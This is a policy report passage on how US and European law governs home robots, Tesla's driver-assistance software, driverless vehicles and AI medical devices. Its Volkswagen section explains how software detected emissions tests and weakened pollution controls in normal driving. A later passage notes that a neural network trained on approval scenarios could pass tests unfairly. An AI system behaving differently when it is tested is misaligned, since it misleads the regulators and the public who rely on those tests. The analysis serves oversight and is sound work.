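Even if the test result is accurate, it does not show how likely the robot is to hurt someone, since a car door can also break a bone. Judging the risk requires knowing whether the robot can reach that force near a person, how reliably its controls prevent this, and whether the later Figure 03 behaves differently. An outside laboratory could answer these questions in a few weeks of testing. No federal rule requires Figure to commission the tests before selling a home robot, so the public is learning about these safety questions from an employment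 dispute.

Injury statistics will not help for some time. The CPSC estimates injuries nationwide from a sample of dozens of emergency rooms. This works for ladders, which millions of people own, but a sample this small could easily miss the first hundred injuries from a product in a few thousand homes.

### Robots for sale and what their makers certify

The Californian company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a 30 kg home humanoid, at $20,000 or $499 a month. In its publicity, 1X emphasised the robot's soft body and low weight. Both are good ways to reduce injuries, but neither is a safety certification. Unitree's small humanoids have cost less, and already approved models may stay on sale.

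When Figure introduced Figure 03 in October 2025, it said the battery had passed UN 38.3. This is the transport test for lithium batteries, so the company was advertising a test it had to pass anyway to ship the robot. A buyer who sees "safety certified" on a humanoid should ask which part a laboratory tested and against which standard. An electrical mark or an FCC number gives no assurance about falls, and no maker can yet be certified to ISO 25785-1 because the standard has not been published.

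### Whether insurers, retailers and courts make standards binding

Defenders of the American system reply that "voluntary" is misleading. A company that ignores a respected standard may struggle to get insurance, find that retailers won't stock its products, and have to explain to a jury why it skipped the test. The CPSC can also consider a failure to meet a voluntary standard when deciding whether to seek a recall.

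Employers have good reason to require compliance with safety standards in their purchase contracts, because injuries can bring OSHA citations and higher insurance premiums. An injured worker usually can't sue the employer but can sue the robot's maker. Insurers also have a long history of supporting safety testing. In the 1890s they were paying for electrical fires, so they helped fund the laboratory that became UL.

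The argument is weaker for homes. Insurers need claims data to price a risk, and home humanoids have produced hardly any. An insurer may respond by excluding robots from a policy, which protects the insurer but not a child in the home. Companies such as 1X also take orders directly from buyers, without a retailer. Retailers must report hazards they learn of and may not sell recalled goods. But CPSC's *Retailers Product Safety and Your Responsibilities* explains that a retailer need not report a hazard if the manufacturer assures it in writing that the hazard has already been reported. This spares the agency duplicate reports but lets the retailer rely on the manufacturer's assurance without an independent check.

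Courts can demand more than an industry's own standards do. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most of their competitors had none either. A company that complies with a CPSC rule can still be liable under state law. The risk of liability gives a careful maker a reason to go beyond UL 3300, but it has less effect on a start-up that may run out of money before the first case reaches trial. Liability also compensates people only after a robot has hurt them.

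Table saws are a good test of whether private pressure is enough to make products safe. Large retailers sell them, insurers cover their makers, and injured users sue. Yet the CPSC estimated that a mandatory rule on blade contact would prevent or lessen 49,176 injuries a year, with benefits of at least $1.28 billion. If private pressure had been enough, far fewer injuries would have been left to prevent. Cost and patents help explain why manufacturers resisted technology that limits these injuries, but a voluntary system is weakest when such obstacles exist. The agency withdrew the proposal in August 2025, saying that it and three others no longer matched its priorities.

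A widely shared video of a robot injuring a child could ruin the whole market for humanoids, which gives their makers an incentive for caution that saw makers lacked. That should make the leading companies careful, but it will do less to restrain a latecomer with little reputation to lose. An insurer or retailer that wanted to screen out such a company would still need a test for falls in the home, which the ISO committee's industrial draft is not meant to provide.

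## Self-driving cars under self-certification and type approval

No federal official in the United States approves a car's driving software before sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the law treats this software much as it treats a household humanoid, although a car can do far more damage. In Europe, a public authority must approve each model, including its driver-assistance software, before it can be sold. Tesla sells driver-assistance software under both systems, which makes them unusually easy to compare.

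Tesla's older product, Autopilot, keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns, changes lanes and handles traffic lights in cities. Despite their names, both are driver assistance systems, which the industry calls Level 2, which means the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards, the car does all the driving for at least part of the trip.

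### What American carmakers certify

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards, which cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags. The carmaker decides what testing is needed, then attaches a label stating that the car complies. The standards include no driving test, and none covers whether a car's software stops at red lights. The closest is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking.

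Under NHTSA's defect authority, a maker must recall a car that poses an unreasonable safety risk even if the car meets every standard. Faulty software can be a defect, just as a faulty brake hose can. Staff begin with a preliminary evaluation, move to an engineering analysis if the evidence still points to a defect, and can then press for a recall. If they doubt that a recall worked, they open a recall query. Since 2021 NHTSA has also ordered companies to report serious crashes that happen while driver assistance or automated driving is in use, or just after. As a result, the agency has better evidence on these cars than the Consumer Product Safety Commission has on robots, though much of it comes from crashes.

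### Two million cars and one software update

| Date | NHTSA action | Vehicles | Concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | Recall | 362,758 | FSD's behaviour at intersections and its response to speed limits |
| December 2023 | Recall | 2,031,220 | Autopilot's weak controls against misuse |
| April 2024 | Recall query | The same 2 million | Whether the December update worked |
| October 2024 | Investigation | About 2.4 million | FSD in poor visibility, after four crashes |
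| October 2025 | Investigation | About 2.88 million | FSD running red lights and entering the wrong lane |

Many of these cars appear in more than one row. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that the largest recall followed a two-year investigation of roughly 1,000 crashes with Autopilot engaged. At least 13 crashes were fatal, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*. In its defect report, which NHTSA quotes, Tesla conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The company sent out an update meant to keep drivers more attentive.

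NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, as updated by January 2026. By comparison, recalls that require a trip to a garage commonly leave a quarter or more of the cars unrepaired.

The 98.8% figure counts cars that received the update and does not measure whether their drivers became more attentive. NHTSA opened the recall query when it closed the Autopilot investigation. ABC 17 News reports two of the agency's objections: part of the fix worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. Some owners of updated cars may therefore never have turned on the stricter setting.

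In a later letter, NHTSA listed 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In five, the driver had accidentally overridden the steering, which turned off the automatic steering but left the cruise control running. Engineers at the agency's test centre also tested cars with the cabin camera obscured, before and after the update, and found no difference in when the warnings to the driver began.

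The 20 crashes alone don't prove that the update failed, because nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how far the updated cars had driven. The camera test is stronger evidence because it compared the two versions directly, although it was preliminary and covered only one condition. Together, the crashes and the test give good reason to doubt the fix, and the 98.8% completion rate doesn't reduce that doubt.

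Tesla's February 2023 recall of FSD was supposed to correct how the software behaved at intersections. But on 9 October 2025, according to the Chinese consultancy 力基咨询's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into reports that FSD ran red lights and entered wrong lanes. The investigation covered eight times as many cars as the recall. The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to the Xinhua dispatch *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered an intersection on red and hit another vehicle.

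The 2023 fix may have worked at the time. Tesla had since replaced much of the hand-written driving code with a neural network, so its cars were running a largely different program by 2025. But a recall corrects one version of the software, and American law does not require the maker to show that the next version keeps the correction. Xinhua reports that Tesla updated its software in the week the investigation opened, so the program under investigation was already changing.

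### How the Netherlands approved Full Self-Driving

Tesla needed permission before any European customer could use FSD. It applied to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of review.

RDW's approval of Tesla's FSD rests on two laws. UN Regulation 171 sets requirements for driver-assistance systems. Where FSD does not fit them, RDW relied on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which allows new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the maker shows at least equivalent safety and environmental protection. According to Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, Tesla needed exemptions because FSD lets drivers take their hands off the wheel outside motorways and may follow the speed of surrounding traffic when it is unsure of the limit. Traficom adds that the regulations assume separate functions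 for tasks such as steering and speed control, whereas FSD handles them in a single "end-to-end" system.

Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla documented compliance with more than 400 requirements, and that the programme included over 13,000 rides with customers and 4,500 track scenarios. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority itself did more than 3,000 hours of testing and over 1,000 test runs, on tracks and public roads, in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. No American agency examined FSD in this way before owners could use it.

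RDW compared test cars running FSD with recent Teslas that lacked it. It first called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", citing its strict driver monitoring. In its June explanation, RDW instead wrote "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test and to what the data could support. At five deaths per billion kilometres, a plausible rate for western Europe, ordinary drivers would cause about 0.01 deaths in 1.8 million km. A test of that length can expose bad driving but provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

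By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million km since approval with "no relevant incidents", according to RDW, but at the death rate used above, only 0.12 deaths would be expected over that distance. NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reported on 1 December that RDW still knew of no incident that had required RDW to intervene. As NodoZone notes, this does not rule out errors that drivers corrected, and RDW has not published how often drivers had to take over.

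European law requires the maker to report data to RDW yearly, and RDW has raised this to monthly for FSD. It can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla. RDW also warns that the European and American versions of the software differ too much for a direct comparison. This is a reason to be cautious both about applying the American crash record to Europe and about Tesla's use of American figures to reassure Europeans.

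### Pressure on the reviewer

Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes hundreds of pages of correspondence between Tesla and European regulators. Tesla repeatedly asked RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, to make its examination less intensive, and had some success in setting the methods. RDW staff often replied in a conciliatory tone, referring to "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts on automated-vehicle regulation who read the exchanges for Reuters raised concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW says contact with manufacturers is routine and does not affect its independence.

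Some contact between Tesla and the reviewing authority is unavoidable, because Tesla's engineers know the system best. The greater worry is that so much depended on one authority's review. Tesla could choose which national authority to approach, and other countries have relied heavily on the Dutch review.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, will not publish its assessment of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, according to *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla had asked for secrecy, and in April 2025 it sought confirmation that the documents would never become public. RDW says it made the decision itself, to protect trade secrets. Six other European regulators also refuse to release FSD test data, including what RDW gave them. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, argues that the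 public interest requires publication of the tests and the analysis.

The secrecy matters more because Tesla's public evidence is poor. IT之家 reports that Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag in cars using FSD, but compared them with a national rate that included minor crashes. It also compared its fairly new cars with an American fleet that averages over 12 years old. Claims Journal explains that in Tesla's European research, the company's trained drivers used FSD while ordinary owners drove the comparison cars. The FSD sample was too small to compare crashes, so Tesla compared events such as honking and hard braking instead. All seven researchers Reuters consulted said the study gave no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

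RDW says it did not rely on the American statistics. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* that the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. According to EVwire, Tesla has since produced a larger study, in which cars using FSD had 4.1 times fewer crashes than manually driven Teslas over 102 million km of European driving. Crash counts are more useful than honk counts, but the study leaves open whether drivers turn the system on mainly where driving is easy, which would make FSD look safer than it is.

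The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels group that campaigns for safer roads, asks for the evidence behind RDW's safety claims in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. Its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) objects that FSD appears to go beyond even the next planned amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC also notes, in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, that the EU has no counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent American body that investigates crashes and can criticise regulators as well as manufacturers.

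### What other countries obtained

An Article 39 approval is initially valid only in the country that grants it. Other countries may recognise it before a committee of EU member states votes on extending it across the EU, and eleven had done so by 1 December. EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. *Tesla Expects Dutch Decision on Self-Driving Technology by April 10* (Sterling, 2026) reported that Tesla hoped for EU-wide approval in the summer. The vote was then delayed beyond October, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says it may take place on 15 December.

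The delay gave sceptical governments a chance to bargain, mainly over speeding. The version that RDW approved let drivers set FSD to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. Tesla argued that the software sometimes misreads limits, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. Sweden's road administration expected the country to vote in favour only if Tesla removed the function, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns*, though EVwire later reported that Sweden had changed its mind. Germany offered its support if Tesla renamed the product and capped the margin at 10%.

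Tesla renamed FSD and cut the margin by which drivers can set it above the speed limit from 50% to 10%. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the highest setting falls from 75 to 55 km/h. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, a car has almost twice as much at 75 km/h as at 55 km/h. The margin now also resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the changes in November, and RDW confirms the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

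This is the clearest example so far of officials using product approval to change how an AI system behaves, and they did it before most Europeans could buy the product. But the feature, which let the car speed on purpose, had passed the Dutch review in April. Other governments removed most of it because they had a vote, and perhaps because deliberate speeding is easy to understand. A subtler fault in the neural network would have attracted less political attention.

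Finland's regulator, Traficom, views FSD positively overall and says it often makes safer decisions than a person. Its main concern is whether the driver can take over in time. A driver whose hands are in their lap must first find the wheel, which may be turning, while watching the traffic. FSD can also react faster than a human, so the driver may have to anticipate a mistake before the car makes it. Because the approval treats the driver's supervision as the main protection against errors, the driver's ability to take over matters more than crash statistics from trained test drivers.

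Not every later update needs a new approval. UN rules require carmakers to run a controlled process for software updates and to consult the approval authority when a change affects what it approved. RDW found that the November changes had no harmful effect on driving and left the existing approval as it was, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). The effect of a lower speed margin is easy to judge, but the effect of retraining the network would be harder to assess. Carmakers also cannot get a plan for future changes approved in advance, as medical device makers can in the United States.

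### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Type approval works only if the product behaves on the road as it did in the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide, about 8.5 million of them in the EU, with software that detected emissions tests from signals such as steering position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during tests and weakened them in normal driving, when emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the American limit.

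A small research project exposed the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, paid West Virginia University to drive diesel cars in America and measure their emissions with on-board equipment. In 2014 the researchers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW in the same study mostly met the limit, so the problem was not diesel engines in general.

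When California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed up, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and, in December 2014, began recalling about 500,000 American cars to install new software. California tested the repaired cars and found only a limited improvement. Regulators then threatened to withhold approval of the next year's models, and Volkswagen confessed in September 2015.

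The Volkswagen case counts against approval before sale in general, not just the European kind. In the United States, manufacturers self-certify vehicle safety, but the EPA certifies emissions before a car goes on sale, and Volkswagen used the software to deceive it too. American regulators caught Volkswagen because they retested the cars after the recall and could refuse the next approval. In Europe, such "defeat devices" had been illegal for years, and European Commission scientists had measured high diesel emissions on the road in 2011. A European Parliament inquiry later found that no authority had looked for the devices.

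The EU responded with Regulation 2018/858, adopted in 2018 and in force for new approvals since September 2020. It made several changes:

- National authorities must test cars already on the market, at a minimum rate of one for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year.
- The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.
- A country can act against a dangerous or non-compliant car even if another country approved it.
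- Authorities face more scrutiny of their own work, as do the private laboratories that test for them.

For a market of 10 million new cars a year, the regulation requires tests on at least about 250 vehicles. Those tests can catch a program that cheats in every car, but not a rare driving error. Separate rules added emissions tests on real roads. The regulation also kept the system that lets carmakers choose where to apply for approval, and Tesla used its Article 39.

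A driving program could pass a test unfairly without anyone intending fraud. If engineers keep training a neural network until it does well on the approval scenarios, it may learn features of the test track that ordinary streets lack. Unannounced tests on public roads, using cars bought from dealers, would help guard against both this and deliberate cheating. RDW's road tests were a partial safeguard, although Tesla knew about the review throughout.

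### Cars without a driver to supervise them

Under American law, a carmaker needs no federal approval for software that controls when a car brakes, provided the car meets federal safety standards. But it may need an exemption to remove the brake pedal, because some of those standards were written for a human driver who brakes with a foot.

Under the main exemption, NHTSA can allow one maker up to 2,500 vehicles a year that don't meet its safety standards. One ground for an exemption is that the vehicles are as safe overall as those that comply. Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles, received the first such exemption for an automated vehicle in 2020. In 2022, NHTSA adapted its crash protection standards to vehicles without steering wheels, which reduced but did not eliminate the need for exemptions.

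Zoox, which Amazon owns, certified its own robotaxi, which has no pedals or steering wheel. NHTSA began questioning that certification in 2023. In August 2025 it closed the matter by granting an exemption for demonstrations, and Zoox agreed to stop saying that the vehicle met all the standards. Tesla's Cybercab is also designed without a steering wheel or pedals, and a regulatory probe had troubled its rollout by September 2026, according to a Claims Journal headline. An exemption gives NHTSA a rare chance to set conditions before a car carries passengers. A driverless car that keeps its steering wheel doesn't need one, however well or badly it drives, although states such as California require their own permits.

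Europe already has two narrow approval routes for self-driving cars. A 2021 UN regulation covers automated lane keeping on motorways, and a 2022 EU regulation lets makers sell up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. A draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving was approved in January 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026). The Dutch approval of FSD concerns driver assistance and is based on Regulation 171 and Article 39, although EVXL credits the draft regulation with making it possible.

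The draft asks the maker for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Authorities would audit the maker's safety management, test the vehicle, and receive reports on its performance in use. Negotiators prepared one version for countries with type approval and another for those with self-certification, so the United States could adopt much of the content without creating an approval authority. A safety case suits a neural network better than a fixed list of tests does, because the maker has to explain why its tests are representative. But it also gives a persuasive maker more room to define "safe enough". Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, thinks self-driving vehicles may reach Finland's roads as early as 2028.

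### The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles

NHTSA deals with accidents and leaves hostile software mostly to the Commerce Department. In January 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a rule on connected vehicles, under emergency economic powers that also cover foreign technology supply chains. The rule restricts systems that connect a car to outside networks and software for automated driving if they have a sufficient link to China or Russia. The link can be ownership, control, or being subject to either country's jurisdiction.

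The ban on software starts with model year 2027, and the ban on connectivity hardware with model year 2030. Starting with model year 2027, carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars with the covered technology, even if they build them in the United States. The rule covers passenger vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), whereas the FCC's robot ban excludes connected vehicles of any weight.

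"Automated driving" here means Level 3 and above. That part of the rule would not cover a Chinese program comparable to FSD that a driver had to supervise, though the rule would still cover the car's internet connection. The boundary makes more sense for liability than for security, because an attacker who altered a Level 2 program might cause a crash as easily as one who altered a Level 3 program.

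Importers and makers file a declaration that their products comply, based on checks of their own suppliers. Some low-risk cases, such as makers of fewer than 1,000 vehicles a year and cars for testing or display, qualify for a general authorisation without an individual application. Others can apply for a specific authorisation, and the bureau decides whether the company's safeguards reduce the risk enough. The bureau can also give an advisory opinion on a planned sale. These procedures don't require a laboratory to search the software for a hidden means of access.

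The rule took longer to make than the FCC's bans on routers and robots. The department asked for information in March 2024, published a proposal in September and finished the rule in January 2025. After hearing from companies, it left heavy trucks and buses for a later rule and gave manufacturers time to replace suppliers. It also exempted older software as long as no Chinese or Russian company continues to maintain it. This exemption reflects a view that the threat comes from code someone in China can still change, rather than from all code written there.

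The rule doesn't address poor security in cars from American or German makers, but it applies according to the supplier's control of the software, which the 65% parts test for robots leaves out. It also names the two governments that worry officials, so a Swedish carmaker with Swedish software doesn't need to apply for anything unless a Chinese owner or supplier brings it under the rule. Volvo Cars falls under the rule because it belongs to China's Geely.

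## Medical devices that contain AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed machine-learning software before sale for about 30 years, under a law that Congress wrote in 1976 with pacemakers and other hardware in mind. Unlike the FCC, it can assess how well a program does its job, and most such products cannot be sold until it is satisfied. Medicine is therefore the longest-running test of whether an old product law can control AI.

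The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About 76% are for radiology, and many of those are programs that read scans and flag findings for a doctor.

### Classes of risk and routes to market

Under federal law, an instrument, machine, implant or program is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A humanoid robot that folds laundry is not a medical device, but it probably would be if its maker sold it to exercise the arms of stroke patients. The FCC's robot ban, which excludes medical devices, would then no longer cover it.

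The law sorts devices into three classes. Class I covers simple items, such as tongue depressors, and most devices in this class need no review. Class II covers moderate risks and includes most scan-reading software. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could cause serious injury if they fail.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) records how the 903 AI-enabled devices the FDA had listed by August 2024 reached the market.

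| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | AI-enabled devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k), named after a section of the law | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one | 877 (97.1%) |
| De Novo | Nothing similar is on sale, and the risk is low or moderate | General rules, plus any special ones the FDA sets, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | 22 (2.4%) |
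| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective | 2 (0.2%) |

The other two devices were exempt from the 510(k) requirement.

Under 510(k), the maker compares its product with an older device, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. This saves a company from proving again what is already known about a familiar product. But the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with something older. Suppose reviewers accept each new tumour-detection program if its detection rate is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. After five generations, the rate could fall from 94% to 84%, even though reviewers never accepted a drop of more than two points at a time. Windecker and colleagues add that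 a device its maker has voluntarily recalled can still serve as a predicate.

Accredited private organisations sometimes do the first review instead of the FDA, although the agency makes the final decision. Nearly half of the 903 devices were eligible for this kind of review.

### A plan for changes the maker has not yet made

A significant change to an authorized device normally needs a new submission. For a program that improves with retraining, this could mean going back to the FDA several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for certain changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says a plan should contain a list of changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. The August 2025 version keeps these three parts.

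One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. With some invented numbers, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The maker lists the changes it wants. It plans to retrain the network so that it catches at least 92% of misplaced tubes, up from 90%, and to make the software work with more brands of X-ray machine. It also states how often it expects to update, whether a person or the software itself will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
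2. It writes the protocol. This covers where new images will come from, how experts will decide the right answer for each one, how the maker will retrain and test the network, and how it will inform users. The test images must stay separate from the training images and should generally come from different hospitals.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, such as the risk that a network retrained mostly on images from new machines gets worse at reading those from old ones.
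4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application and authorizes it along with the device.
5. Months later, the maker retrains the network and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the maker records the results, updates the labelling and releases it without asking the FDA again. If it fails, the maker can't release it under the plan.

The test needs enough X-rays of misplaced tubes to show that the new network meets the 92% target. If the network catches 95 of 100 misplaced tubes, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 89%, so the maker has not shown that it meets the target. If it catches 475 of 500, the plausible minimum is about 93%, and it passes. The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, since a program that flagged every X-ray would catch every misplaced tube.

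In another FDA example, the maker uses the same images to train the network to recognise a collapsed lung, which it does as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes. The maker still needs a new submission because the plan didn't include collapsed lungs. The maker also needs one in an example about software that recommends ventilator settings, where the change is in the plan but the maker has to use a different standard for determining the right answer from the one it promised. A maker that departs from its plan and sells the result generally breaks the law, and the FDA can ask a court to seize the product or stop its sale.

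Europe's Machinery Regulation also treats planned changes leniently, but for most machines nobody outside the company has to read the plan. The FDA's version is stricter because a reviewer approves both the change and the test before the maker can rely on them. The agency also recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. That suits a program with one job, but such a plan would be much harder to write for a humanoid robot that does hundreds of chores.

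The agency will consider plans for software that changes itself as it learns from new data. It warns that these plans are more complex and suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go.

### What Congress added in 2022

The FDA proposed change control plans in a discussion paper in 2019 and accepted one for heart ultrasound software in 2020. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change that follows an authorized plan does not require a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval.

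This only partly supports the claim that governments can manage AI without new law. The 1976 framework was enough for the FDA to examine hundreds of learned programs and refuse bad ones. It worked less well for programs that keep changing, because it required a new submission after each significant change. The FDA had begun approving plans for such changes without Congress, but the amendment put the practice on firm legal ground. This short amendment to an existing statute was far smaller than a general AI act, and it worked because the FDA already had reviewers who could judge the plans. A similar clause would not have the same effect in a law whose enforcers never examine how the software behaves.

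The 2022 legislation also added section 524B, on cybersecurity. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The application must include:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
- evidence that the maker has processes to keep the device and related systems secure, with regular patches for known problems and urgent patches for critical ones;
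- a software bill of materials that lists commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

The section took effect in March 2023. Since October 2023, the FDA has been ready to reject an application that lacks this material before reviewing the rest.

Makers therefore submit safety and security evidence in one file. This suits products such as infusion pumps, because a patient who gets ten times the right dose is in the same danger whether the cause was a bug or an intruder. A fixed limit on the dose protects against both. The combined file also helps when safety and security conflict. A hospital wants a security patch quickly, but any change to the software could affect how the device treats patients. The FDA generally doesn't require a new submission for patches that only strengthen security, so it avoided the problem that forced the FCC to issue a waiver for robots.

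Section 524B applies the same way wherever a device is made. It does not cover devices already in use unless the maker files a new application. In January 2025 the FDA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that patient monitors from the Chinese company Contec contained a backdoor and sent patient data to an outside address. Hospitals had to disconnect the monitors or stop using them. Even a bill of materials might not have revealed the backdoor, because it lists components but not what the maker's own code does.

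### How well clearance predicts performance

A 510(k) clearance does not require a trial in which doctors use the device on new patients. Windecker and colleagues searched the FDA's public summaries for clinical studies of any kind and found one for 505 of the 903 devices, or 56%. The summaries for 218 devices stated that no clinical study had been done, and those for 180 did not mention whether one had. Only 12 devices had a randomized trial. Fewer than a third of the 505 studies broke down results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age. The FDA may have seen more evidence in the confidential files, but a hospital choosing a product has only the summaries.

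Two groups of researchers then asked whether devices with less evidence do worse. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices had 182 recall events between them, of which 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

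In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined Windecker's 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Summary does not say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
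| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of those with one (first two rows), but most of that gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues accounted for whether a product includes hardware and for other differences. Hardware can overheat or break, and products that include it had almost six times the recall rate of pure software (last two rows). For a typical radiology product, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. They still count missing study information as a risk factor, but only because they accepted an 80% probability of higher risk as sufficient evidence, which is a low bar.

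Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their figure of 2.8 probably overstates the effect of missing validation. Recalls are also a poor measure of how well a program works. People notice when a scanner overheats, but a program that misses one tumour in ten may never be recalled, because nobody compares its results with what happened to the patients. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's sample but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hasty launches. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units and have more staff looking for faults.

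A third study, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), looked for evidence that patients benefit from the AI-enabled devices authorized by early December 2025. It linked only 34 of them to a registered trial, and only three trials mainly measured whether patients fared better, for example by living longer or having fewer strokes. The search relied mainly on links on the FDA's pages, so it may have missed some trials. Not every device needs a trial of this kind. For a program that measures the volume of a heart chamber, it may be enough to show that it is as accurate as a technician. The case for such a trial is stronger for a program that sets the order in which doctors read brain scans, because it can delay treatment for patients it ranks too low.

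On this evidence, clearance is a reasonable sign that a program did well on images its maker collected, but a much weaker sign of how it will do in a hospital with older machines or different patients. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. That would keep the first approval quick and give the maker a reason, which it now largely lacks, to find out how the program performs afterwards.

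### Wellness products, advice for doctors and chatbots

Congress narrowed the definition of a device in 2016 by excluding several kinds of software. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Another covers clinical decision support software, which gives recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must let professionals check the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the recommendation itself, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. Software that reads scans therefore remains a device even if professionals can check the basis for its recommendations.

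In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on both categories in ways that favour industry. More wearable products that estimate readings such as blood pressure can now count as wellness products, if the maker sells them for general fitness and makes no medical claims. The agency also said it would generally not enforce the device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Earlier guidance had treated a single specific recommendation as a sign that the software was a device. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says the rules for software that does count as a device have not changed.

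The boundary depends heavily on what companies say about their products. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that analyses users' data and gives them wellness recommendations. The company said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA.

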